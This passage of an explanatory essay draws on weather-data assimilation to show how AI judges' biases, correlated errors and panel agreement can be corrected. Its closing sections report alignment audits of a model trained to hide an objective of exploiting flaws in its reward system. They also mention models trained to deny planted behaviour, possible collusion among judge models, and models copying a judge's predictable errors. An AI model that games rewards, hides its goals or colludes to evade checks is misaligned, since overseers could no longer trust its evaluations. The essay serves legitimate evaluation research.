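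The method treats the model as unbiased. If the model is too cold, the system can lower the satellite readings too far, as happened in ERA5's stratosphere between 2000 and 2006. The next analysis is then also too cold, and the satellite data can no longer reveal the error.

### How anchor observations limit the drift

To prevent this, centres leave some observations, called anchor observations, uncorrected during assimilation. The main ones come from weather balloons and radio occultation. ECMWF writes in its training slides, "We choose which observations we want to correct and which observations we trust."

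Eyre worked out how much anchors help in a simple system with one variable. If nothing held it back, the model would drift towards a climate of its own with a bias of M. Let w₁ be the weight that the analysis gives to anchors, w₂ the weight it gives to bias-corrected observations, and γ a measure of how fast the model drifts in each cycle. If the anchors are unbiased, the analysis bias settles at

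M × γ(1 − w₁ − w₂) / [γ(1 − w₂) + w₁]

Eyre chose w₁ = w₂ = 0.2 and γ = 0.1 to imitate the Met Office's global system. For a model whose own climate is 2 °C too warm, the formula gives these results when the total weight on observations stays at 0.4:

| Weight on anchors | Weight on corrected observations | Bias left in the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 °C |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.43 °C |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.71 °C |
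| 0.05 | 0.35 | 1.04 °C |
| 0 | 0.4 | 2.00 °C |

Without anchors, the corrected observations do nothing to stop the drift, however many there are. Even with the Met Office's settings, the background and analysis kept roughly 30% of the model's bias, which was more than Eyre expected. The share would vary from place to place.

Anchors can be biased too. With the Met Office's settings, an anchor that reads 0.5 °C too warm would add about 0.4 °C to the analysis. *The importance of the timing of anchor observations* (Fowler, Francis and colleagues, 2025) points out that a biased anchor does more harm when it gets more weight.

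The theory therefore doesn't give a minimum number of anchors. The correction depends on their combined weight, which a centre can increase with more anchors or more precise ones, and on their location. *The effective use of anchor observations in variational bias correction* (Francis, Fowler and colleagues, 2023) shows that anchors work best when they measure the same quantities in the same places as the satellite. Anchors elsewhere can help if the model has a similar bias in both places and its errors in the two places are strongly correlated. But if the model is biased over land and not over sea, balloons launched from land can make the correction of satellite data over the sea worse. Francis and colleagues consider humidity in the upper troposphere especially vulnerable, because models have known biases there and balloons measure it only sparsely.

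The timing of anchors also matters in 4D-Var. Fowler and colleagues found that anchors late in the assimilation window are generally better for correcting satellite data, because by then the model's bias has built up enough for the anchors to reveal it. However, very precise late anchors can worsen the estimate of the atmosphere at the start of the window.

Scoring forecasts against a centre's own analysis can understate the value of anchor observations. Using a toy model of the atmosphere with 40 variables, Fowler and colleagues removed half of the anchors and measured how much worse the forecasts became. The forecasts seemed to worsen less when scored against the analysis than when scored against the known truth. A centre that relied on scores against its own analysis might therefore cut the observations that keep that analysis close to the truth.

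### Prediction-powered inference, step by step

*Variational bias correction of satellite oceanographic measurements incorporating observations of the bias* describes an ocean forecasting scheme that uses the differences between biased satellite measurements and anchors as direct evidence of the satellite's bias. Testers can do something similar with an AI judge by comparing its verdicts with trusted labels on the same transcripts.

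This correction is needed even when the agreement rate is high. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) used GPT-4 to label answers to a set of exam questions, on which it was 84% accurate. They used those labels to score Claude Sonnet and two hypothetical versions of it, made by replacing some of its wrong answers with right ones. The three came out in exactly the wrong order. If 10% of labels are wrong, each score can shift by up to ten points either way, so only a true gap of more than 20 points would guarantee the right ranking without further assumptions.

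Prediction-powered inference corrects the average score in three steps:

1. Calculate the judge's average score on a large set of cases.
2. On a small random sample that people have also labelled, subtract the judge's average from the people's average.
3. Add this difference to the judge's average on the large set.

Suppose a judge flags 12% of 10,000 transcripts for rule violations. People and the judge both label another 400, drawn at random from the same source:

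| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People flag | 30 | 6 | 36 |
| People pass | 20 | 344 | 364 |
| Total | 50 | 350 | 400 |

On these 400, the judge flags 12.5% and people flag 9%, so the judge's rate is 3.5 points too high. The corrected estimate for the large set is 12% − 3.5% = 8.5%.

The uncertainty comes from the judge's rate and the correction. The judge's rate on the large set has a variance of 0.12 × 0.88 / 10,000, or about 0.00001. For the correction, the difference between the two labels is −1 in 5% of cases, +1 in 1.5% and zero in the rest, which gives a variance of 0.065 − 0.035² = 0.0638. Dividing by the 400 human-labelled cases gives 0.00016, so the correction is much less certain than the judge's rate. The square root of the summed variances gives a standard error of 1.30 percentage points. The 400 human labels alone would give an estimate of 9% with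 a standard error of 1.43 points, so the 10,000 extra verdicts add very little precision.

A better version gives the judge only as much influence as it deserves:

estimate = people's rate on the 400 + λ × (judge's rate on the 10,000 − judge's rate on the 400)

Setting λ to 1 gives the plain correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The idea is that the judge flagged slightly more of the 400 than of the 10,000, so the sample probably contained slightly more violations than usual, and the people's 9% should come down a little. How far depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the people's. With n labelled cases and N others, the best weight is

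λ = covariance of the labels and verdicts / [(1 + n/N) × variance of the verdicts]

The covariance is 0.075 − 0.09 × 0.125 = 0.0638 and the variance of the verdicts is 0.125 × 0.875 = 0.109, so λ is about 0.56. The estimate becomes 9 − 0.56 × 0.5 = 8.7%, with a standard error of 1.07 points. Matching this precision with human labels alone would take about 710 of them, so the judge's verdicts replace about 310 human labels.

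This weighting also protects against a useless judge. If the verdicts were unrelated to the labels, λ would be close to zero and the estimate would depend almost entirely on the human labels. The judge can be biased, but the labels must be right and the labelled cases must be a random sample of the kind of transcript in the large set. If people labelled only short transcripts, the correction could be wrong for long ones, much as a satellite correction based on balloon measurements over land can be wrong over the sea.

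*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) extends the method to search results, where people label single documents but the score is for a whole query. Combining 30 human-labelled queries with Claude 3 Sonnet's verdicts on 60,000 others reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about as much as labelling 18 more queries would. The verdicts cost $946. Using only 3,000 gave nearly the same precision and would have cost about $47 at the same price per query. Beyond about 100 verdicts per labelled query, a more precise score requires more human labels.

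In a live shopping search system, Divekar used 100 human labels and 8,400 verdicts to rank three versions. An experiment with real customers confirmed the ranking. Divekar could not distinguish the versions using the uncorrected verdicts alone.

### Correcting by sensitivity and specificity

Epidemiologists have used an older correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes it for AI judges. The method needs two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of real violations that the judge flags, which is 30 of 36 in the example, or 83.3%. Specificity is the share of clean transcripts that it passes, which is 344 of 364, or 94.5%. Since the judge's flags include real violations and false alarms,

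flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the 10,000 transcripts this is 0.065 / 0.778, or 8.4%. The result is close to the others, but its standard error is about 1.6 points, larger than the standard error from the 400 labels alone. The formula does not use the fact that people flagged 9% of a random sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found this correction less efficient than weighted prediction-powered inference.

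In return, the labelled set doesn't have to contain violations at their natural rate. Testers could label 200 violations and 200 clean transcripts, which would measure sensitivity much better than 36 violations. They could also reuse the two numbers for every later model without collecting new labels, as long as the judge makes errors at the same rates on all of them.

This condition can easily fail. Suppose a new model actually breaks the rules in 10% of transcripts, more than the old model's 8.4%, but its violations are harder to detect, so the judge catches only half of them. With the same false alarm rate as before, the judge flags 9.9% of the new model's transcripts. Correcting this rate with the old sensitivity and specificity gives an estimate of 5.7%. The raw scores already made the worse model look better by 2.1 points, and the correction widens the gap to about 2.6.

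Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same failure in real data. Two judges marked answers to biology questions by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was really 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The estimates of its lead were:

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Sensitivity and specificity, shared by both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
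| Sensitivity and specificity, separate for each model | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Weighted prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +13.7 |

With Mistral Large as judge, the shared correction favored the wrong model, and its 95% interval of −49 to −19 points excluded the true value. Separate corrections gave an interval of −64 to +53 points, too wide to show which model was better. Prediction-powered inference identified the better model but overstated its lead, and its interval of 6 to 24 points also missed the true value.

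The errors grew so large because the formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, and dividing by a small number magnifies any mistake. This measure of judge quality is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one no better than chance. For Mistral Large it was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Fiedler recommends reporting it for each model, along with the difference between models. But testers need labels for each model to calculate it, which takes away much of the saving from sharing a correction. Even a small difference doesn't guarantee an accurate correction. On maths questions, the difference was small enough to be due to chance, yet with Mistral Large the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two models were practically tied.

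Researchers already use this correction on a large scale. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to classify pairs of comments from different reviewers of scientific papers as similar or dissimilar. The study measured the model's error rates on 164 labelled pairs and applied them to 65,704 pairs, on the stated assumption that the rates were constant. GPT-5.4 misclassified 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs as similar. For rare events, the corrected rate depends heavily on this small count. If the model classified 5% of a set of pairs as similar, the correction would give 2.2%. With one false match among the 94 it would give 4.6%, and with five it would give zero.

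If a judge flags nothing, the corrected rate is zero or negative whatever sensitivity the tester assumes, so the formula can't recover the missed defects. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with AI agents that handle transactions, in which people confirmed 23 defects and the judge reported none. If people had labelled a random sample, prediction-powered inference would give such a judge no weight and estimate the rate from the human labels alone.

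### Why a weak judge saves at most half of the labels

Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on how many labels any such correction can save. It depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. Even with unlimited verdicts, adding the judge can multiply the effective number of labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

In the example with 400 labels, ρ² is 0.45 and the limit is 1.83, equivalent to about 730 labels. The 10,000 verdicts already gave the equivalent of 710 labels, so a million more would hardly help.

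The paper's main theorem covers the case where the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the scored model is right. In that case, ρ² can't exceed one half. The multiplier is then at most 2, so the judge can save at most half of the labels.

For example, suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong, and the judge also makes 100 errors. In the best case, the judge catches all 100 wrong answers and wrongly flags 100 right ones. Even then, only half of its flags are correct, ρ² is 0.44 and the multiplier is 1.8. If the judge instead misses 50 wrong answers and wrongly flags 50 right ones, the multiplier drops to 1.25.

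The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The trusted labels are correct, and both labels and verdicts are yes-or-no. (A slightly weaker version covers judges that give a continuous score.)
- The labelled cases are an independent random sample.
- The correction is unbiased on average.
- The correction uses only the labels and verdicts, and not the content of the cases.

A method might do better, for instance, by accounting for the judge's unreliability on long transcripts or by allowing a small bias to reduce random error.

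The limit can also apply to a judge that is much more capable than the model it scores. In a safety test, the model is "right" when it doesn't break the rules. If it breaks them in 1% of transcripts, the limit applies to every judge that is wrong in 1% or more, and few judges of subtle misconduct are likely to be more accurate than that. The judge in the worked example is just accurate enough to fall outside the theorem, because it agrees with people on 93.5% of transcripts and the model behaves well in 91%, but its multiplier is still below 2.

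In experiments on exam questions and chat answers, Dorner and colleagues saw multipliers above 2 only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones. The limit matters less when judging is much easier than doing the task. A judge that can read a reliable test log may almost always be right about whether a model lied about the result, even if the judge couldn't have fixed the bug.

### Correcting a judge within groups

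A single correction for all transcripts can hide opposite errors in different groups. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's error rates in the estimate and has a version that lets them differ between groups of outputs. Another approach is to correct the judge's individual verdicts.

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) uses a small set of trusted labels to correct judges that compare two answers and estimate the probability that people would prefer the first. Such a judge is calibrated if people prefer the first answer in 80% of the cases where its estimate is 80%. Suppose it gives that estimate for 1,000 comparisons, and people prefer the first answer in 80% of them overall. They prefer it 70% of the time in the 500 comparisons where it is much longer, and 90% of the time in the other 500. The judge overrates long answers, but a check of all 1,000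 comparisons together would miss this.

Multicalibration requires the judge's confidence to match how often it is correct, at each level of confidence and within many overlapping groups. The groups can be based on an answer's length, its position or whether it came from the judge's own model family. The CallM method learns the corrections from human-labelled comparisons, using the judge's original confidence and a numerical summary of the text. On five sets of comparisons, it reduced the errors within groups and improved the judge's predictions of people's preferences.

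The method can reduce biases that nobody has named, but only if the numerical summary contains enough information about the pattern of errors. The paper proves that a judge can be perfectly calibrated on everything the summary captures and still be biased in a group it doesn't capture. Naming a group removes this problem for that group, leaving a statistical tolerance that is looser for smaller groups. By the paper's formula, the tolerance is about ten times looser for a group that makes up 1% of comparisons than for one that includes them all, if the judge's confidence is similar in both.

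This suggests treating each scored model as a group to deal with Fiedler's problem. A new model would still need some labels of its own before anyone could correct the judge's errors on it.

### When the judge is more accurate than the people

All these methods treat the trusted labels as the truth, so they reproduce the labels' errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 transcripts contain a violation. Hurried reviewers catch 60 and wrongly flag 10, while the judge catches 90 and wrongly flags 15. The judge's estimate of the violation rate is 10.5%, half a point too high, but prediction-powered inference moves it to the reviewers' 7%, three points too low.

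The judge would also look much worse than it is. If its errors are independent of the reviewers', about 51 of its 105 flags would count as false alarms, although only 15 are. Even a perfect judge would have a ρ² of only 0.48 against these reviewers, so under the formula it would appear to save slightly less than half of the labels. A low correlation may therefore reflect poor labels rather than a poor judge.

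More labels of the same quality would only make the wrong answer look more certain. With plenty of verdicts from this judge, 400 quick labels would give an estimate near 7% with a standard error of about 1.0 point. If the same budget paid for 100 careful, error-free labels, the estimate would be near 10% with a standard error of about 1.5 points. The second estimate is clearly better, despite its larger standard error. Careful labelling could mean giving reviewers more time and the action logs, and auditing their labels as described earlier.

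Letting a strong model supply the missing labels would be risky. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), experts scored 15 of 54 software directories, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. The paper describes this as a weakness, because for most of the test, agreement with the "ground truth" means agreement with another model's labels. In weather terms, the 15 expert-scored directories are anchors and the other 39 are bias-corrected observations. Adding more labels from the calibrated model would be like moving down the table of anchor weights, where the analysis drifts further towards the weather model's own climate.

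A judge can be more accurate than people on questions of fact, such as whether a model ran a test. But if the question is how many people would find an answer insulting, a judge is wrong if its answer differs from what a good sample of people report.

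## Estimating errors when no trusted labels exist

Correcting an AI judge takes at least a few trusted labels, and sometimes testers have none. Meteorologists face the same problem when several instruments measure something whose true value nobody knows. Two instruments aren't enough to estimate each one's error, because a difference between them could come from either. Three are enough if their errors are independent.

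### Three sources and no truth

Imagine three instruments that measure the humidity over the same island every day for a year. If their errors are independent and none has a bias, the error identity loses its covariance term. The mean squared difference between any two instruments (D) is then the sum of their error variances (V):

D₁₂ = V₁ + V₂

D₁₃ = V₁ + V₃

D₂₃ = V₂ + V₃

Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third leaves 2V₁, so

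V₁ = (D₁₂ + D₁₃ − D₂₃) / 2

The same steps give the other two variances. For example, if the mean squared differences are 7, 9 and 10, the error variances are 3, 4 and 6.

This method is called the three-cornered hat. Rieckh and Anthes (2018), in *Evaluating two methods of estimating error variances using simulated data sets*, trace it to a 1974 paper on atomic clocks, which are hard to check because few clocks are more accurate. Triple collocation, a closely related method that Ad Stoffelen developed in the 1990s for near-surface winds, also estimates how to rescale the sources to make them comparable.

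Now suppose the errors of the first two instruments have a covariance of 1. Their mean squared difference falls from 7 to 5, while the other two differences stay at 9 and 10. The formula gives these results:

| Instrument | True error variance | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 |

The estimated error variances of the two related instruments are too low, and the third instrument's is too high, each by exactly the covariance. The ranking is still correct here, but it can be wrong in other cases. If the true variances are 4, 4 and 3 and the covariance between the first two is 2, the estimates are 2, 2 and 5, so the best instrument appears to be the worst.

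Rieckh and Anthes tested how much correlated errors distort the estimates. They treated a year of humidity profiles near a Japanese island as the truth and added errors of known size to make three data sets. When the errors of two data sets had a correlation of 0.2, the method underestimated the typical errors of those two by 9% and 12% and overestimated those of the third data set by 8%. When the correlation was nearly 0.5, it underestimated the first two by 18% and 37% and overestimated the third by about 15%.

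### Can an analysis be one of the three?

Researchers disagree about whether an analysis or reanalysis is independent enough for this method. *Estimating observation and model error variances using multiple data sets* (Anthes and Rieckh, 2018) compared data from weather balloons, radio occultation, a US forecasting model and ERA-Interim at Guam and three Japanese stations. ERA-Interim had the smallest estimated errors. It had assimilated the balloon and radio occultation data, but Anthes and Rieckh argue that it uses so many other observations that its errors can't be closely correlated with those of any one source.

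Using four sources also allowed a check, because each source belongs to three different trios and each trio gives an estimate of its error. The three estimates were similar, which is reassuring about errors that only two sources share. But if the errors of every pair of sources have the same covariance, all the trios agree and every estimate is too low by that covariance.

One of their data sets shows how a prior can make a source look accurate. Deriving humidity from radio occultation measurements requires extra information, and one version took it from ERA-Interim. That version's estimated humidity error shrank towards zero at about 12 km, although the measurements contain little information about water vapour at that height. The estimated error of a version that didn't take this information from ERA-Interim kept growing with height. The prior may well have improved the humidity values,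 but it also brought them closer to one of the sources used to judge them.

*Distilling deep optical flow stereo methods to retrieve dense three-dimensional wind fields* (2026) is stricter. It compares a new way of estimating winds from satellite images with weather balloons and with the satellite winds that weather centres already use. It leaves out ERA5, which assimilates both of the existing sources and so would seem to have almost no error. The two kinds of satellite wind could share errors. According to the paper, this would shift both of their error estimates equally and leave their ranking intact, but the comparison with the balloons could be wrong.

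*The Relationship Between Two Methods for Estimating Uncertainties in Data Assimilation*, by Todling, Semane and colleagues, works out what happens when the three sources are an observation, the background forecast and the analysis made from them. In the earlier thermometer example, the mean squared differences are 5 between thermometer and background, 3.2 between thermometer and analysis, and 0.2 between background and analysis. The formula gives 4 for the thermometer and 1 for the background. Both are correct because the covariance terms cancel. For the analysis it gives −0.8, but the correct value is 0.8.

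The two correct values satisfy a check that Desroziers, Berre and colleagues (2005) proposed in *Diagnosis of observation, background, and analysis error statistics in observation space*, and that centres often use to test their assumed errors. The average of (o − a)(o − b) should equal the assumed observation error variance, and the average of (a − b)(o − b) should equal the assumed background error variance. A centre that wrongly assumed a variance of 1 for the thermometer would give it a weight of 0.5 and get 2.5 from the first average instead of 1, which would reveal the mistake. But if it assumed 2.5 for both the thermometer and the background, it would get 2.5 from both averages and pass, although the true values are 4 and 1. According to Bormann (2026), in the ECMWF training lecture *Observation errors*, the check assumes a linear system, weights that match the true errors, and no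 correlation between observation and background errors. Any of these assumptions may be false, so Bormann recommends using several such checks.

### Inferring a judge's accuracy from agreement

Statisticians have a similar method for labels. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated how often observers made mistakes in patient records when nobody knew the true answers. Their method starts with a guess at the answers, such as the majority vote. It estimates each observer's error rates from that guess, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

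Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, found a more direct solution based on the covariances between the labels. It is easiest to see if half of the transcripts are deceptive and each judge makes mistakes equally often on both kinds. Let s be twice a judge's accuracy minus 1, and let c be twice the agreement between two judges minus 1. If their errors are independent, then

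c₁₂ = s₁ × s₂

With three judges, this gives

s₁ = √(c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃)

Suppose the first judge agrees with the second on 74% of transcripts and with the third on 66%, and the second and third agree with each other on 62%. The c values are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, and s₁ is 0.8. Without any labeled transcripts, this gives accuracies of 90% for the first judge, 80% for the second and 70% for the third.

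The method assumes that the transcripts are independent and that most judges do better than chance. The second assumption is needed because judges with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would agree with one another exactly as often as these three. The method also assumes that, given the true label, the judges make mistakes independently. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) suggests that this may nearly hold for advisers who haven't communicated, or for algorithms with different designs or sources of information. Language models trained on overlapping text fit that description poorly.

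Related judges distort the result much as related instruments do. Suppose judges A and B are each wrong on 20% of transcripts, and both are wrong on 12%, when independent errors would put that at 4%. Judge C is 85% accurate and its errors are independent of theirs. A and B agree on 84% of transcripts, and each agrees with C on 71%:

| Judge | True accuracy | Accuracy inferred from agreement |
|---|---|---|
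| A | 80% | 91% |
| B | 80% | 91% |
| C | 85% | 75% |

Adding judges doesn't help if they all have the same weakness. If every judge on a panel is wrong about the same 100 of 1,000 transcripts and makes another 100 independent mistakes, each judge is 80% accurate. The method would estimate 90%, however many judges there are, because it treats the 100 shared mistakes as correct answers. For the same reason, *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes that a common measure of disagreement on a panel is zero whenever the vote is unanimous, whether the judges are all right or all wrong.

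### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this overlap using two public collections of results on multiple-choice questions with known answers. In one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement above chance is expected, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would also tend to choose them. But more accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

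Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated more accurate ones.

For a panel, the effect depends on the average correlation ρ between the errors of two judges. If k judges have equal error variances, the variance of their average error is 1 + (k − 1)ρ times what it would be if they were independent. The panel therefore contains as much information as this number of independent judges:

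k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

As k grows, this approaches 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.39, even a thousand judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent ones.

Two studies from 2026 calculated this figure for real panels. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested several panels on pairs of answers, where the task was to choose the better one:

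| Panel | Study | Average error correlation | Equivalent number of independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families | Kohli | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models, each with two prompts | Hossain and colleagues | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Hossain and colleagues | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading models and five small open ones | Hossain and colleagues | 0.19 | 3.8 |

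Using judges from different companies didn't solve the problem. In Kohli's study, the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

A unanimous vote was also much weaker evidence than it seemed. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of Kohli's 1,000 items, and 29 of those answers (9%) were wrong. If the judges had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong.

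That study took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. Some of the judges' shared mistakes may therefore be reasonable minority opinions. But ambiguity doesn't explain all of them, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 on the items where at least 80% of people agreed. On the three datasets of this kind that Kohli used, groups of ten human votes were worth between four and six. That comparison is rough because the human votes came from the same pool that defined the right answers.

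The high correlation among the three leading models also needs caution. They were right on 91–93% of the pairs, so a few faulty labels could affect it. Suppose each model is marked wrong on 8% of pairs, but on half of those the label is wrong and all three models are right. Even if their real mistakes were independent, the measured correlation would be about 0.48. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the labels barely affected the result for the small models, but those models were wrong on more than a third of the pairs, so a few faulty labels would affect their result less.

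### What a panel is still good for

A panel with more independent information can be less accurate. On the same pairs, the majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel of eleven, even though the mixed panel was equivalent to far more independent judges. On a safety dataset, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%. The three leading models averaged 71% individually on that dataset, so their majority vote was slightly less accurate than their average.

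Testers can easily overstate their evidence by counting every vote separately. Ten judges comparing two systems on 100 prompts cast 1,000 votes, but on only 100 independent cases. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of this size from one part of their data. In 28% of the samples, the difference was statistically significant when every vote counted separately but not when each prompt counted once.

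More elaborate ways of combining the votes have helped little. Kohli's panel was right 72.0% of the time with a simple majority vote and 70.7% with Dawid and Skene's method. Nine judges with the same error rates, but whose errors were independent, would have reached about 94%. On another dataset, the best single judge was right 84.2% of the time and the panel 77.7%, although identifying that judge required labels.

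Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) prove in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* that the problem can persist with any number of judges. Even if every judge is better than chance, the whole panel may sometimes agree on the wrong answer. A method that assumes independence counts that agreement as overwhelming evidence, so adding judges doesn't lower its error rate. If the pattern of agreement differs between deceptive and honest transcripts, a method that uses both patterns can avoid those mistakes. Their method, which models the dependence between judges, beat the standard ones on three real datasets.

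Another approach asks each model to predict what the others will say. Qiu, Carroll and Allen illustrate it in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* with a puzzle about how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around a circle of radius 3. The answer is four, but most people say three. Someone who knows the answer can often predict that others will say three, while those who say three don't expect anyone to say four. Whoever predicts the others' answers better therefore probably has more expertise, even when outnumbered.

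This is an advantage over counting votes, but it works only if at least one panel member has the right answer. It also assumes that the models are honest and start from the same beliefs, and Qiu and colleagues say that preventing collusion is an open problem. An alignment evaluation can't just assume honesty, since honesty is often what it is meant to measure.

Measuring how much judges' errors overlap takes trusted labels too, because agreement alone doesn't show whether the judges are all right or all wrong. It may not take many, since the estimate in Kohli's data became stable after about 200 labelled items. Hossain and colleagues also recommend a small trusted set, both to measure the overlap and to choose a voting method. When they used 100 labelled examples to choose a method for each of eight other datasets, plain majority voting won every time.

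### Simulating the truth

When meteorologists have no known truth to compare against, they can simulate one. The earlier NASA study of own-analysis scores treated one model's run as the real weather and gave artificial observations of it to a different model. This method is called an observing system simulation experiment. According to Privé and Errico's *Observing System Simulation Experiments*, it is usually used to estimate, before a new satellite or other instrument has produced any real data, how much that instrument would improve forecasts.

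The second model has to differ from the first because a forecast made with the first would contain no model error. Its starting conditions would be slightly wrong, but its physics would exactly match that of the simulated weather. Meteorologists call this the identical-twin problem.

The thermometer example shows the effect. When the same model produces both the weather and the forecast, the error variance grows by a factor of 1.25 between analyses, as before. When the models differ, suppose that the forecasting model's own mistakes add another 1.5 each time. A centre wants to know how much it would gain from a second thermometer, as good as the first and with independent errors. Once the errors settle down, the analysis error variances are:

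| | Same model | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| One thermometer | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Two thermometers | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Reduction | 0.4 (50%) | 0.8 (40%) |

The identical twin makes the analysis look much more accurate than it would be in practice. It exaggerates the percentage gain from the new thermometer but understates the absolute gain. In *Identical Twin NR*, a 2007 NOAA discussion among specialists, Stoffelen similarly argued that with a perfect model, a few observations can bring the analysis close to the truth, so a new instrument may seem to add little. Identical twins can still be useful for research. Privé and Errico (2013) ran both kinds of experiment at NASA to study the roles of errors in the model and in the starting conditions.

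Even two different models may be too similar, since modellers often use the same simplifications for clouds or turbulence. Centres therefore calibrate the simulation against real data. For example, they can remove an existing instrument from both the real system and the simulated one and compare how much worse the forecasts become. If removing weather balloons raises the real forecast error by 4% but the simulated error by only 2%, the simulation understates the balloons' value, and its estimate for a new satellite is probably unreliable too. Researchers can then adjust the simulated observation errors and repeat the test. Stoffelen argued that only a full, calibrated experiment with different models can measure an instrument's absolute value.

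### Testing an audit on planted behaviour

AI developers can create a known truth by training a model to have a hidden behaviour, then check whether an audit finds it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scores answers during training, and asked four teams who didn't know this to investigate. Three teams found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only talk to the model and had no access to its weights or training data, did not.

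Automated auditors had more difficulty with the same model. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Anthropic reports that an AI agent identified the hidden objective in 13% of its attempts. The success rate rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations.

Because the researchers knew which objective had been planted, these rates don't depend on an AI judge's opinion of whether the model was aligned. But they all come from one model with one planted objective, and could be very different for another. An audit also needs testing on models with nothing planted in them, because an auditor that reports a hidden objective in every model would find all the planted ones without being able to tell which models had them.

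It is less clear how well the rates apply to behaviour that arises by itself. Developers usually plant a behaviour by briefly training the model on examples or documents about it, which may leave obvious traces. A tendency that develops gradually during ordinary training could be spread across many situations and hard to describe in a sentence. But planted behaviour could also be harder to detect, because a developer can train the model to deny it, while a natural fault may be obvious to anyone who asks the right question.

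An audit can also become an identical-twin experiment if one language model writes the documents used to plant a behaviour, plays the auditor and judges the transcripts. The audit may then succeed because the planted behaviour matches that model's idea of misconduct. Using different models for these jobs would help, but less than it seems to if their errors are as correlated as those of the judge panels.

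Testers could calibrate an audit by running it on older models with naturally arising faults that people have since confirmed, as weather centres calibrate a simulation. Suppose the audit finds 18 of 20 planted faults but only 9 of 20 natural ones, and gives no false alarms. If testers think there is a 20% chance that a new model has such a fault, an audit that finds nothing would reduce that to about 2% at the detection rate for planted faults, but only to about 12% at the rate for natural ones. Even the natural rate may be too optimistic, because it includes only faults that somebody noticed.

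## Scoring models that were trained on the reference

In the earlier examples, forecasts and references shared errors mainly because they had a common origin, such as the same forecasting model or the same faulty thermometers. Most AI weather models are tied more closely to the reference because they were trained to reproduce it. If ERA5 contains an error that a model can predict, the model gets a better training score by copying it. In Bowler and colleagues' experiment, tuning just one setting against the analysis led to a worse value. Pangu-Weather has about 256 million adjustable parameters, according to *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models* (Bonavita, 2023). A language model trained on an AI judge's verdicts can likewise get a better training score by copying the judge's predictable errors.

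### Which errors a model should inherit

Developers tune physical models to match observations, whereas an AI model learns to reproduce the next analysis. Wahl (2026), in *Observation-based verification of AI weather prediction models*, argues that testing an AI model against station observations should therefore show the reanalysis's errors. If ERA5 is 1 °C too warm in a valley, a model that has learned ERA5 perfectly will be about 1 °C too warm there too. If the model's error is larger than ERA5's, it may be emulating ERA5 poorly, while a smaller error raises the question of whether the model has extra information and where it came from.

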